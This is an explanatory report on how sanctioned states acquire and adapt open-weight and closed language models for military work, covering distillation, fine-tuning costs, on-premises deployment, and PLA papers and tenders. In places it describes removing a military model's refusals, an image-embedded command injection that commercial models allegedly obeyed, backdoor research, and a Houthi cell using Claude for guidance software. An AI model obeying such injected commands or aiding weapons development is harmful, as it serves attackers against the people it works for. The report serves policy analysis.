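# Military AI in states under sanctions: copied and modified commercial models in weapons work

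## What is a sanctioned state denied, and what can it still obtain?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to write prose and computer code or answer technical questions. Companies build them for commercial customers, but armed forces and weapons designers can use them too, including those in states that other governments try to keep from getting advanced technology. The main cases are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with the Houthi authorities who govern northern Yemen. All of them are under sanctions in the broad sense that other governments deny them military technology or dual-use technology, meaning civilian goods with military applications. Their legal positions differ a good deal, however, and these differences determine who must withhold which technology from them.

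### Sanctions, embargoes and export controls

UN sanctions come from the Security Council and bind every member state. National sanctions come from a single government, or from the European Union acting for its members, and bind only people and companies under its jurisdiction. National sanctions usually freeze assets and forbid dealings with named persons, though a comprehensive programme forbids nearly all trade. Either the UN or a government can impose an arms embargo, which covers only weapons and help with weapons. Under export controls, a company needs a licence from its government to ship a listed item abroad or sell to a listed buyer, and the government may refuse. The best-known list of buyers is the US Department of Commerce's Entity List.

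| | UN sanctions | National sanctions | Arms embargo | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Since 2006 | Near-total, from the US and its allies | UN | Near-total |
| Iran | Back since September 2025; Russia and China deny that they are in force | Comprehensive from the US, extensive from the EU and UK | UN (disputed), US, EU | Near-total from the US |
| Russia | None | Broad, from the US, EU, UK and allies, mostly since 2022 | US, EU, UK | Broad, including chips and other electronics |
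| China | None | On particular companies and people | US and EU, since 1989 | Advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, military buyers |

China faces an arms embargo dating from the Tiananmen killings and a growing set of export controls, above all on chips. The European half of the embargo rests on a political declaration that each member state applies in its own way. No government has put China under comprehensive sanctions, and Western companies trade with it in most goods. The Houthi movement, which is not a state, has been under a UN arms embargo since 2015.

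Russia and China can also veto Security Council action, and both have used the veto to weaken the policing of UN sanctions on other states. In 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, though the sanctions stayed in place. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) recounts that the panel had documented Russia's own violations.

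Iran's case is more complicated. The Council lifted its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, with a mechanism for bringing them back. All the UN measures returned in September 2025, after France, Britain and Germany accused Tehran of violating the deal. Russia holds that Resolution 2231, which gave the deal its force, expired on 18 October 2025 and left the Council no legal basis for dealing with the matter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the Iran expert panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The veto had limited effect. Nichols (2026) notes in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had already been empty for a year because Council members could not agree on whom to appoint. Two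 weeks after the veto, Washington was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body, according to Massoud (2026) in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

Most of the Security Council considers Iran to be under UN sanctions, but two of Iran's most likely technology suppliers do not. American and European sanctions apply either way.

### Weights, and why possession of them matters

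A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine its output for a given input. The largest models have trillions of them. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. Running the finished model to get an answer, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips.

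Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without asking permission. They can also alter it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, makes the usual distinction between open-weight and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets customers use the model only through its own service or an approved connection. Fully open-source models also come with their training data and code. Most models that people call "open" are only open-weight, but the weights are enough to run and alter them.

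Sanctions and export controls mainly limit a state's ability to train models and its access to closed ones. American rules restrict China's purchases of the advanced chips used to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for all other countries, including American allies (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, leave China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of supported countries.

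### Three routes to a capable model

The simplest way around both obstacles is to download published weights. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each, so the model takes up roughly 2.8 terabytes and would fit on a hard disk or two. Running it is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, a kind that data centres bought in great numbers from 2023. Smaller models need much less memory, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

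A state that takes this route gets the complete model. Hamdi Malik, in the Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, points out that downloaded weights run without an internet connection on any machine with enough computing power, outside the developer's monitoring and enforcement. Nobody can cut such a user off, because even if Hugging Face took a model's page down, copies would remain on other sites and private disks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a foundation that no company can change or shut down among the real benefits of private hosting. But it also says, as quoted by The Decoder, that the same property creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

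A developer can reduce a model's dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The published model still seems to have much of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. When AISI tested it on three new simulated computer networks, it did about as well at attacking them as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

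Distillation takes more work. The state, or a company in it, sends a very large number of questions to a closed model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Developers routinely do this legitimately with their own models. Luong describes how DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, transferred the reasoning behaviour of its R1 model to much smaller ones, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider forbids it in its terms, and the people collecting the answers then usually work through disguised accounts.

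Distillation gives the state a new set of weights that it can run and alter. The student model resembles the teacher in the skills that the questions exercised, but may be much weaker in others. The teacher's weights never leave the provider. Outsiders can interfere only while the state is questioning the teacher, when the provider can detect the accounts and close them. Once the student exists, it is as far out of reach as any downloaded model. Distillation also needs hardware for training as well as inference, which puts it beyond some states that could manage a download. Those states may still benefit, because if a well-equipped developer distils a closed model and publishes the student's weights, anyone can download them.

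A user in a country that a provider of closed models does not serve can still reach those models through a reseller, a front company abroad, or an account that appears to belong to someone elsewhere. This gives the state access to the best models on sale without the need for advanced chips, but the state keeps only the outputs it saves. The provider keeps the weights, can log every exchange, and can end the access as soon as it works out who the customer is.

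Even after a ban cuts off further help from a model, the code and other outputs a user has saved may still matter. Malik cites a case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, in which a weapons engineering cell in Houthi-held territory used Claude to develop guidance software. The cell's rocket test apparently failed, and Anthropic found no evidence of an operational weapon. But by the time the company intervened, the engineers had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and that they could keep using without Claude.

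### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

The download route matters much more because open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December 2026 it had reached 93 days. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

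The lag has not fallen steadily towards zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had reported the previous autumn.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. If so, the public tests somewhat understate the gap, and a military user with an unusual problem should expect a gap closer to eight to ten months.

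Cybersecurity is of clear military interest, and the lag there is longer than the headline figure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short, narrow problems and about seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI's earlier estimate, for models released through most of 2025, was six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

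All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese developers keep pace, calls it "very, very likely" that OpenAI and Anthropic have far stronger models internally, since they often test models for months before release while their Chinese competitors release theirs sooner. If so, the gap between the models Iran can download and these companies' best models is more than three months, though outsiders cannot measure how much more.

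A lag measured in months also doesn't show whether the older capability is good enough for the job. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading models. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, it took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. None of these tests measures weapons engineering, where the gap could be wider or narrower.

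### Who supplies the weights

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi leads on Raschka's general measure and GLM leads on Epoch AI's cyber index. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest family of derivatives on the site. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, while the leading American ones mostly do not. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to the shortage of chips.

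China's armed forces can therefore draw on domestic models close to the frontier, and chips are the main thing foreigners can still withhold from them. Russia, Iran and North Korea get their models mainly from a group of Chinese companies that answer to Beijing, and Western governments have little direct control over what those companies publish. The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 worldwide.

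The three states would also lose little, at present, if the Chinese companies stopped publishing. They would keep everything already released. For newer models, they could turn to the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than Kimi.

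## How is a commercial model adapted for military use?

An army that downloads an open-weight model gets a general-purpose assistant that hasn't been trained on the army's internal manuals and can't access its files. The best version may also be too big for the computers on a secure network. Engineers deal with these problems much as they would for a bank or a hospital. They choose a base model, fine-tune it on documents from the field, connect it to document stores and software tools, compress it, and install it on a closed network, which has no internet connection.

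A research institute of NORINCO, the Chinese state arms maker, described much of this process in a patent application in late 2024. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, summarises the design. It starts from a military model based on ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Engineers would collect intelligence from open sources, human agents, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical study of weapons, and sort it into nine datasets. From these they would build a set of worked examples for fine-tuning, checked by military specialists, and a searchable store, updated in real time. China granted the patent in May 2025, but the patent doesn't show that anyone has built the system or uses it.

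### The base model and the training data

Developers choose a base model mostly by weighing its ability against the hardware it needs. They often support several sizes for this reason, and they can replace the base when a better one appears. DataExa, a company in Xiamen that sells a military model called Tianji, seems to have switched models in this way. Haver found that in 2023 DataExa's development platform included ChatGLM, Meta's Llama and BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project, and that Tianji's intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM. A patent application that DataExa filed in September 2024 uses Alibaba's Qwen instead. Buyers may see only the seller's brand. According to The Star's *How could China’s military use AI?* (2025), the company EverReach AI offered an assistant for military commanders at a Chinese expo, based on a model it had developed from other open-source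 ones.

Engineers can reuse the same training data each time they move to a new base model. Language models now do much of the clerical work of preparing that data. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner AI, an American company, made 1.6 million training records from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document. A second used the summary as context to write questions and answers about each passage, and a third checked every pair and passed, repaired or discarded it. The company used the surviving pairs to tune gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. EdgeRunner works for the American military, but anyone can download the base model and the training software.

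Small projects can assemble their data by hand. *Wuxin* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the engineering university of China's People's Armed Police built a question-answering model about training injuries. The team selected about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from a public Chinese medical collection of 108,000 questions and added about 500 from research literature, including military medical and sports journals.

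### Low-rank fine-tuning

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are tables of numbers that multiply the input at each stage. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

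W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Engineers set the rank, r, far below d and k. B starts filled with zeros, so the correction is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Chinese military researchers turned into ChatBIT contains matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26.2 million numbers each. If W is one of these matrices, then at rank 16, B and A hold 16 × 5,120 = 81,920 numbers each, or about 164,000 together. Engineers who train B and A therefore train 0.6% as many numbers as they would by adjusting W itself.

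This works because adapting a model to a narrow task usually takes a change that is simple compared with what W already encodes. Hu and his colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices 12,288 numbers wide in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. The method also cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, since training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. The correction took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a complete copy of the model. An army could therefore keep one base model and several small add-ons, such as one for logistics and another for intelligence summaries. Engineers can also add BA to W permanently, so that the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

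Studies differ on how low-rank tuning compares with full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues tested it against a memory-saving form of full fine-tuning on the smallest Qwen2 model, which has half a billion parameters. Full fine-tuning scored 30.6 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers, while low-rank tuning scored 3.1. However, they list only one learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and low-rank tuning generally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports research in which low-rank tuning matched full fine-tuning "when configured correctly", so the gap in Zhu's results probably reflects the settings more than the method. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights, so models with equal test scores aren't necessarily the same.

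Altering a model's weights can also remove many of its refusals to answer. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) raised a military-tuned model's answer rate by 66.5 percentage points, with an average relative loss of 2% on other military tasks.

### What the training costs

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, every parameter requires two operations to run the model forwards, two to carry the error back through the network, and two to work out how the parameter should change.

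Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is roughly 75 million English words, takes

6 × 13 billion × 100 million ≈ 7.8 × 10^18 operations.

Training the same model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, which is 20,000 times as many. Low-rank tuning takes even less computation than full fine-tuning. Because the original weights stay fixed, it skips most of the last two of the six operations that full training needs per parameter for each token, leaving about four. This agrees with Hugging Face's figure of roughly 67% of the computation for full training.

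On Chinese chips, fine-tuning a model takes far less time than training one from scratch. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, rates Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at 320 trillion operations per second. If training software got a third of that in practice, a single chip would take about 20 hours to do the fine-tuning and 46 years to train the model from scratch. A developer with a thousand chips could do the full training in 17 days, but would first have to get the chips and make them work together.

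Real projects use more computing power than a single run. EdgeRunner's engineers made over 40 runs before settling on their final settings, and using models to write and check 1.6 million records takes computing power too. But 40 runs of the size worked out above would use only a five-hundredth of the computing power of the original training. In the smallest project, Zhu and colleagues tuned their model in 11 to 18 minutes on one Nvidia chip with 24 gigabytes of memory.

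### Connecting the model to documents and tools

Fine-tuning is a poor way to keep a model current, because each change in the facts requires more training. According to Haver's summary, an August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued that large models cannot replace up-to-date intelligence because they work like encyclopedias and can draw only on their training data.

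Developers usually adapt a commercial model through retrieval. Software splits an organisation's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts that too, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. NORINCO's searchable store works this way. The model's weights stay the same, so staff can add a report and use it minutes later, or withdraw one that turns out to be false. EdgeRunner's product also links its answers to the passages they draw on, so readers can check the original.

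A model that answers from retrieved documents depends on their accuracy. If one is forged, the model may repeat its false claims and cite it as a source. According to Haver, Chinese military researchers warn that rivals could use generative AI to produce fake technical papers and mislead their analysts.

Developers can also adapt a model by connecting it to software tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, for example by searching a database or running a simulation, and the result goes back to the model as text. An agent repeats this cycle many times with little supervision. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that DataExa launched an agent called MilClaw in March 2026, and describes it as a military version of the autonomous agent OpenClaw. Tools let a model use specialized programs for exact calculations,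 but they also allow its mistakes to lead to actions.

### Fitting the model on a closed network

Running a model locally depends above all on memory. A model stored at 16 bits needs two bytes per parameter. Compression, or quantisation, rounds each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, which loses some precision but often has little effect on the answers. EdgeRunner trained its model at 16 bits and then compressed most of it to 4, and its published test results are for the compressed version. At 4 bits, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a powerful laptop.

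Tianji is an example of a larger installation. *China: Technosphere* reports that DataExa offers it with 7, 14, 72 or more than 130 billion parameters, and that running the largest version locally takes what appear to be six Huawei Ascend 910-series chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. The table lists only the memory needed for the weights.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | 64 GB chips needed at 16 bits | 64 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
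|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 72 billion | 144 GB | 72 GB | 36 GB | 3 | 1 |
| 130 billion | 260 GB | 130 GB | 65 GB | 5 | 2 |

The six reported chips have 384 gigabytes of memory in total. The uncompressed 130-billion-parameter model takes up 260 gigabytes, leaving 124 for the text it is processing, which is enough for several users at once. The text needs more memory as documents get longer and more people use the system at the same time. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 65 gigabytes, slightly more than the 64 on a single chip.

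Equipment on this scale is an ordinary commercial product in China. CTyun sells a server with eight Ascend 910B chips and a total of 512 gigabytes of memory for training and running DeepSeek models on the customer's own premises. CAICT's *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025), a Chinese state institute's report on such ready-made machines, describes their spread through government, medicine, finance, manufacturing and energy. Military suppliers build similar machines. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes one supplier, 100 Trust, which is eligible for classified projects and bases its computing hardware mainly on Huawei processors.

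The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would need six of CTyun's servers. A national headquarters could house them, but a field unit probably couldn't. Many military users will therefore run models much weaker than the best open-weight ones, however quickly the best ones improve.

A local system keeps working when the enemy cuts the network, but its users have to bring in every update themselves and find faults without the developer's help.

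DataExa's customers reportedly include a military command that uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport. A joint operations centre reportedly cut the time taken to assess a threat, assign a target and judge the damage to eight seconds. China: Technosphere repeats these accounts without independent tests, and the eight-second figure does not measure accuracy. Haver advises scepticism about such claims, since sellers have reason to exaggerate.

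### What adaptation cannot supply

Classified data can't be downloaded, and even a state with plenty of its own will find it awkward to use. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, whose work Haver reviews, complained in 2023 that they had too little suitable text for training models on defence technology, and listed the use of state secrets and sensitive intelligence among the difficulties. A model trained on secrets can reveal them in its answers, so it needs the same protection as the documents. Retrieval makes the secrets easier to protect, because the software can check a user's clearance before it opens a file.

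Testing a tuned model requires experts who know the right answers. EdgeRunner had three US Army officers check three of its four test sets and a former army cyber specialist write the other. The company reported that its small model matched or beat GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, in most comparisons. The result is strongest for general military knowledge, where the small model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 on 5,000 questions at the medium reasoning setting. On the cyber test, it made 39% more errors at that setting, but the test had only 142 questions, so the difference could have been chance, and the company counted it as a tie. GPT-5 was clearly better on combat medicine at the high setting. Three of the four tests came from an automated process like the one that produced the training data, which may have favoured the tuned model. The questions cover doctrine and procedure,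 so a good score is little evidence that the model could help a weapons engineer.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less reliable. When Zhu and colleagues asked a conventionally fine-tuned version of their model "Who are you?", it produced advice on treating neck pain. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it answers other questions badly. Tuning on good examples can reduce false statements within a subject, but any given answer may still be wrong, and a fluent mistake about a fuel mixture or a grid reference can be hard to spot.

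The most basic limit is the ability of the base model. Zhu and colleagues list their base model's score on a standard test of primary-school arithmetic as 40 out of 100, and training it on 2,500 examples about sprains and fractures won't make it capable of engineering work. When EdgeRunner's engineers added reasoning written by a larger model to their training data, performance fell every time. They suspect that simple question-and-answer pairs worked best because the training was meant only to add knowledge, not to improve reasoning. Teaching a model new skills is possible, but it takes much more training, or distillation from a stronger model.

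### Why small vision models steer most drones

Public discussion of "military AI" often confuses language models, which take in and produce text, with the vision models used in drones, which identify and locate objects in camera images. Many drones use neither, because a person flies them or they follow preset coordinates. When a neural network helps steer a drone, it is usually a small vision model working with conventional flight-control software.

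Speed is one reason to use a small vision model on a drone rather than a language model. A camera taking 30 pictures a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds. A small vision model has a few million parameters and can process a picture in a single pass. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Suppose a drone carried a 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to 3.5 gigabytes, on a board that reads 50 gigabytes of memory per second. Each token would take at least 70 milliseconds, so a 20-token sentence would take at least 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the drone would fly at least 42 metres in that time.

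Weight and power use also matter because both shorten the flight. Ultralytics, which publishes the widely used YOLO family of vision models, describes running them quickly and at low power on small boards with Huawei chips, for civilian uses such as robots, factory inspection and smart cameras. Their output is also more useful for steering than a sentence, because flight software can act directly on an object's position in the picture, while a sentence would need interpreting and might be wrong.

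A military vehicle can use both self-driving software and a language model. Asia Times reports that the Chinese company Landship showed a self-driving military vehicle, the Xingji P60, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2025. Landship said it had combined its civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's language models to process information and make decisions. A vehicle that already has driving software doesn't need a language model to stay on the road, but the company's description doesn't make clear exactly which tasks each system handles.

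In weapons work, engineers mostly use language models during development. The models can explain a technical paper or help write and debug the software that later runs on the weapon, as Claude did for the engineers in Houthi-held territory. The finished weapon may not contain a language model.

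## What do the Chinese military's own papers and tenders show?

China is the best-documented case, because researchers in its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish in academic journals and PLA units post tenders (public requests for goods or services) online. A paper is evidence that its authors tried a method, and sometimes that the method did well in their own test, while a tender is evidence that a unit wanted something. Neither proves that soldiers use a model, and secret projects don't appear in these sources.

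### ChatBIT and the Llama experiments

ChatBIT was the first case to draw wide attention. Zhang, Li and colleagues described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024). They wanted a model that could answer questions about military intelligence from public sources without making things up, so they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected from the internet. Two of the six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body, and the others at universities in Beijing.

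Reuters made the project widely known that November, in a report that the Taipei Times carried. According to Reuters, ChatBIT outperformed models "about 90 percent as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they defined performance. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) traces the 90% figure to Vicuna-13B rather than to ChatBIT. Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, was the model that Zhang and colleagues chose for comparison, and it had allegedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance.

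The ChatBIT paper's abstract names four measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on all four, but a model just trained on military dialogues will tend to use more of the expected vocabulary, whether or not its facts are right. Cheung also repeats an example in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. That is better evidence of knowledge, though the developers picked the example.

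Accounts also differ on the base model. Reuters called it Llama 2, but the abstract lists LLaMA-13B. Cheung describes a model that Meta introduced in February 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens, which fits the first Llama. Either way, the model was old and small by the time the news came out. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch.

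Zhang and colleagues hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters found no statement that it had entered service. Meta said any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. Its licence forbade military use, but the company could do little to enforce the ban once the weights were public.

Two other Llama projects came closer to weapons work than ChatBIT did. Researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming an enemy's radar in simulated air combat, while a separate learning program handled moment-to-moment reactions. Cheung reports that the combination raised the simulation's reward score by about 25% to 31%. The researchers defined that reward themselves, so the gain doesn't show how well an aircraft would jam a real radar. A NORINCO institute used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in its work on simulated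 troops meant to adapt to terrain and enemy movements in training exercises.

### Learning from closed American models

Military researchers could also use models they could not download. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation from July 2026, reported that they had trained their own models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown Foundation researcher who had written about ChatBIT, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters added about two dozen military-linked cases. Jamestown published Cheung's own account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026).

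The clearest example comes from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted software that could summarise what a piece of source code does, usually in one sentence. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 write summaries and used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

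Reuters describes GPT-3.5 as processing "sensitive military source code", but the purpose of the project was to avoid sending secret code to OpenAI. The researchers more likely gave GPT-3.5 harmless code to summarise and kept the sensitive code for the student model.

Civilian programmers also worry about sending code to outside companies. *Distilled GPT for source code summarization* (2024), presented at a software engineering conference in California, offers the same solution, which is to distil a GPT model. The task is mundane, but automating it could still save time for people who maintain military software. The Unit 96941 paper matters mainly because a military unit got a useful skill out of a closed American model and kept it.

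It's less clear what the unit does. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung says it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because its number begins with 96 and the PLA assigns all such numbers to that force. Both descriptions would be right if the unit does intelligence or cyber work for the missile troops. Even then, a tool for summarising code would not be evidence that GPT-3.5 had helped to design a missile.

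Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's early 2024 models, to generate training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content, which makes it a tool for censorship or surveillance more than for war. Anthropic replied that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, according to the fuller Reuters text on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

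A third project involved Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) collected step-by-step reasoning from a large model and fine-tuned a small one on it. Cheung says the large model was OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers took eight answers to each question and corrected the weak ones by hand. Their abstract describes a general method for logic and mathematics and doesn't mention a military task. But the armed police co-author, Shen Jianan, shares a name with a co-author of a paper in the same journal issue about Aiwu, a military model system for crewed and uncrewed platforms. If they are the same person, at least one of the researchers behind the general method also did military research.

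### How far the distillation papers can be trusted

Reuters reviewed more than 80 documents, not all of which describe copying from an American model. The three projects above are the only military-linked ones that Cheung's article describes as training a model on the outputs of a named American one. The full review may contain more.

Much of the rest concerns ordinary distillation, which makes a large model smaller. Reuters cites a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets when its communications were cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science did something similar for target recognition in simulated operations at sea. Both uses are closer to combat than summarising code, but Reuters doesn't say that either team distilled an American model. They could have compressed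 their own models.

Cheung's references also need checking before anyone relies on them. He describes an experiment in which researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude allegedly obeyed them. He cites endnote 9 for this, but that endnote lists a paper on attacking the watermarks in neural networks. He cites endnote 10 for a paper on removing watermarks, but the title listed there concerns classifying text on limited hardware. He cites endnote 13 for the North University classifier, but the paper listed there is on hidden commands in military command systems. The three endnotes seem to have been switched, and the authors' names in his text are wrong in the same way.

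Those are slips in the notes, but some of his interpretations don't fit the titles either:

- Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide where a copied model came from. Its title is about planting a backdoor, or secret behaviour, in a model that several parties train together. His own endnote explains that distillation makes the tampering harder to notice.
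- A group that included the Air Force Engineering University built a stand-in for a model it could not inspect and developed attacks on the stand-in. Cheung thinks the aim was to prepare for copying models. The title describes an attack method, and the money came from a project on securing military data.
- He credits a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group with building tools for intelligence collection and malware detection, but the title he cites is a survey of how others use language models to analyse cyber threats.

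Military research on how to fool or corrupt models may be dangerous, but the danger is different from that of copying. The watermark paper is relevant to copying because a developer may use a watermark to recognise its own model's outputs in someone else's model. Without the mismatched and misread papers, the evidence supports less than the headlines claimed. It shows that a few military-linked teams trained small models on the outputs of American ones, for limited tasks, and published the results.

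The papers also describe old work. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication, so the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. He concludes that they show the least the PLA can do now. That is reasonable, but they don't show how much more it can do. Researchers who wanted a teacher model today could use a strong Chinese one and would not have to deceive a foreign company.

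The PLA now also worries that others could copy its models. In January 2026, according to Reuters, researchers at the Army Engineering University published a paper on how an outsider could reproduce a model's abilities without access to its weights. They proposed ways to mask the information its answers reveal.

### What units ask to buy

Tenders are more recent than papers and closer to what units need. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). They picked out the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

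The PLA wanted software to follow world events and predict unrest, translate Ukrainian documents, identify submarines from sonar data and produce deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a system that would use large language models to gather information online about targets for psychological operations. Probasco and colleagues link the PLA's interest in decision-making software partly to its doubts about its own officers.

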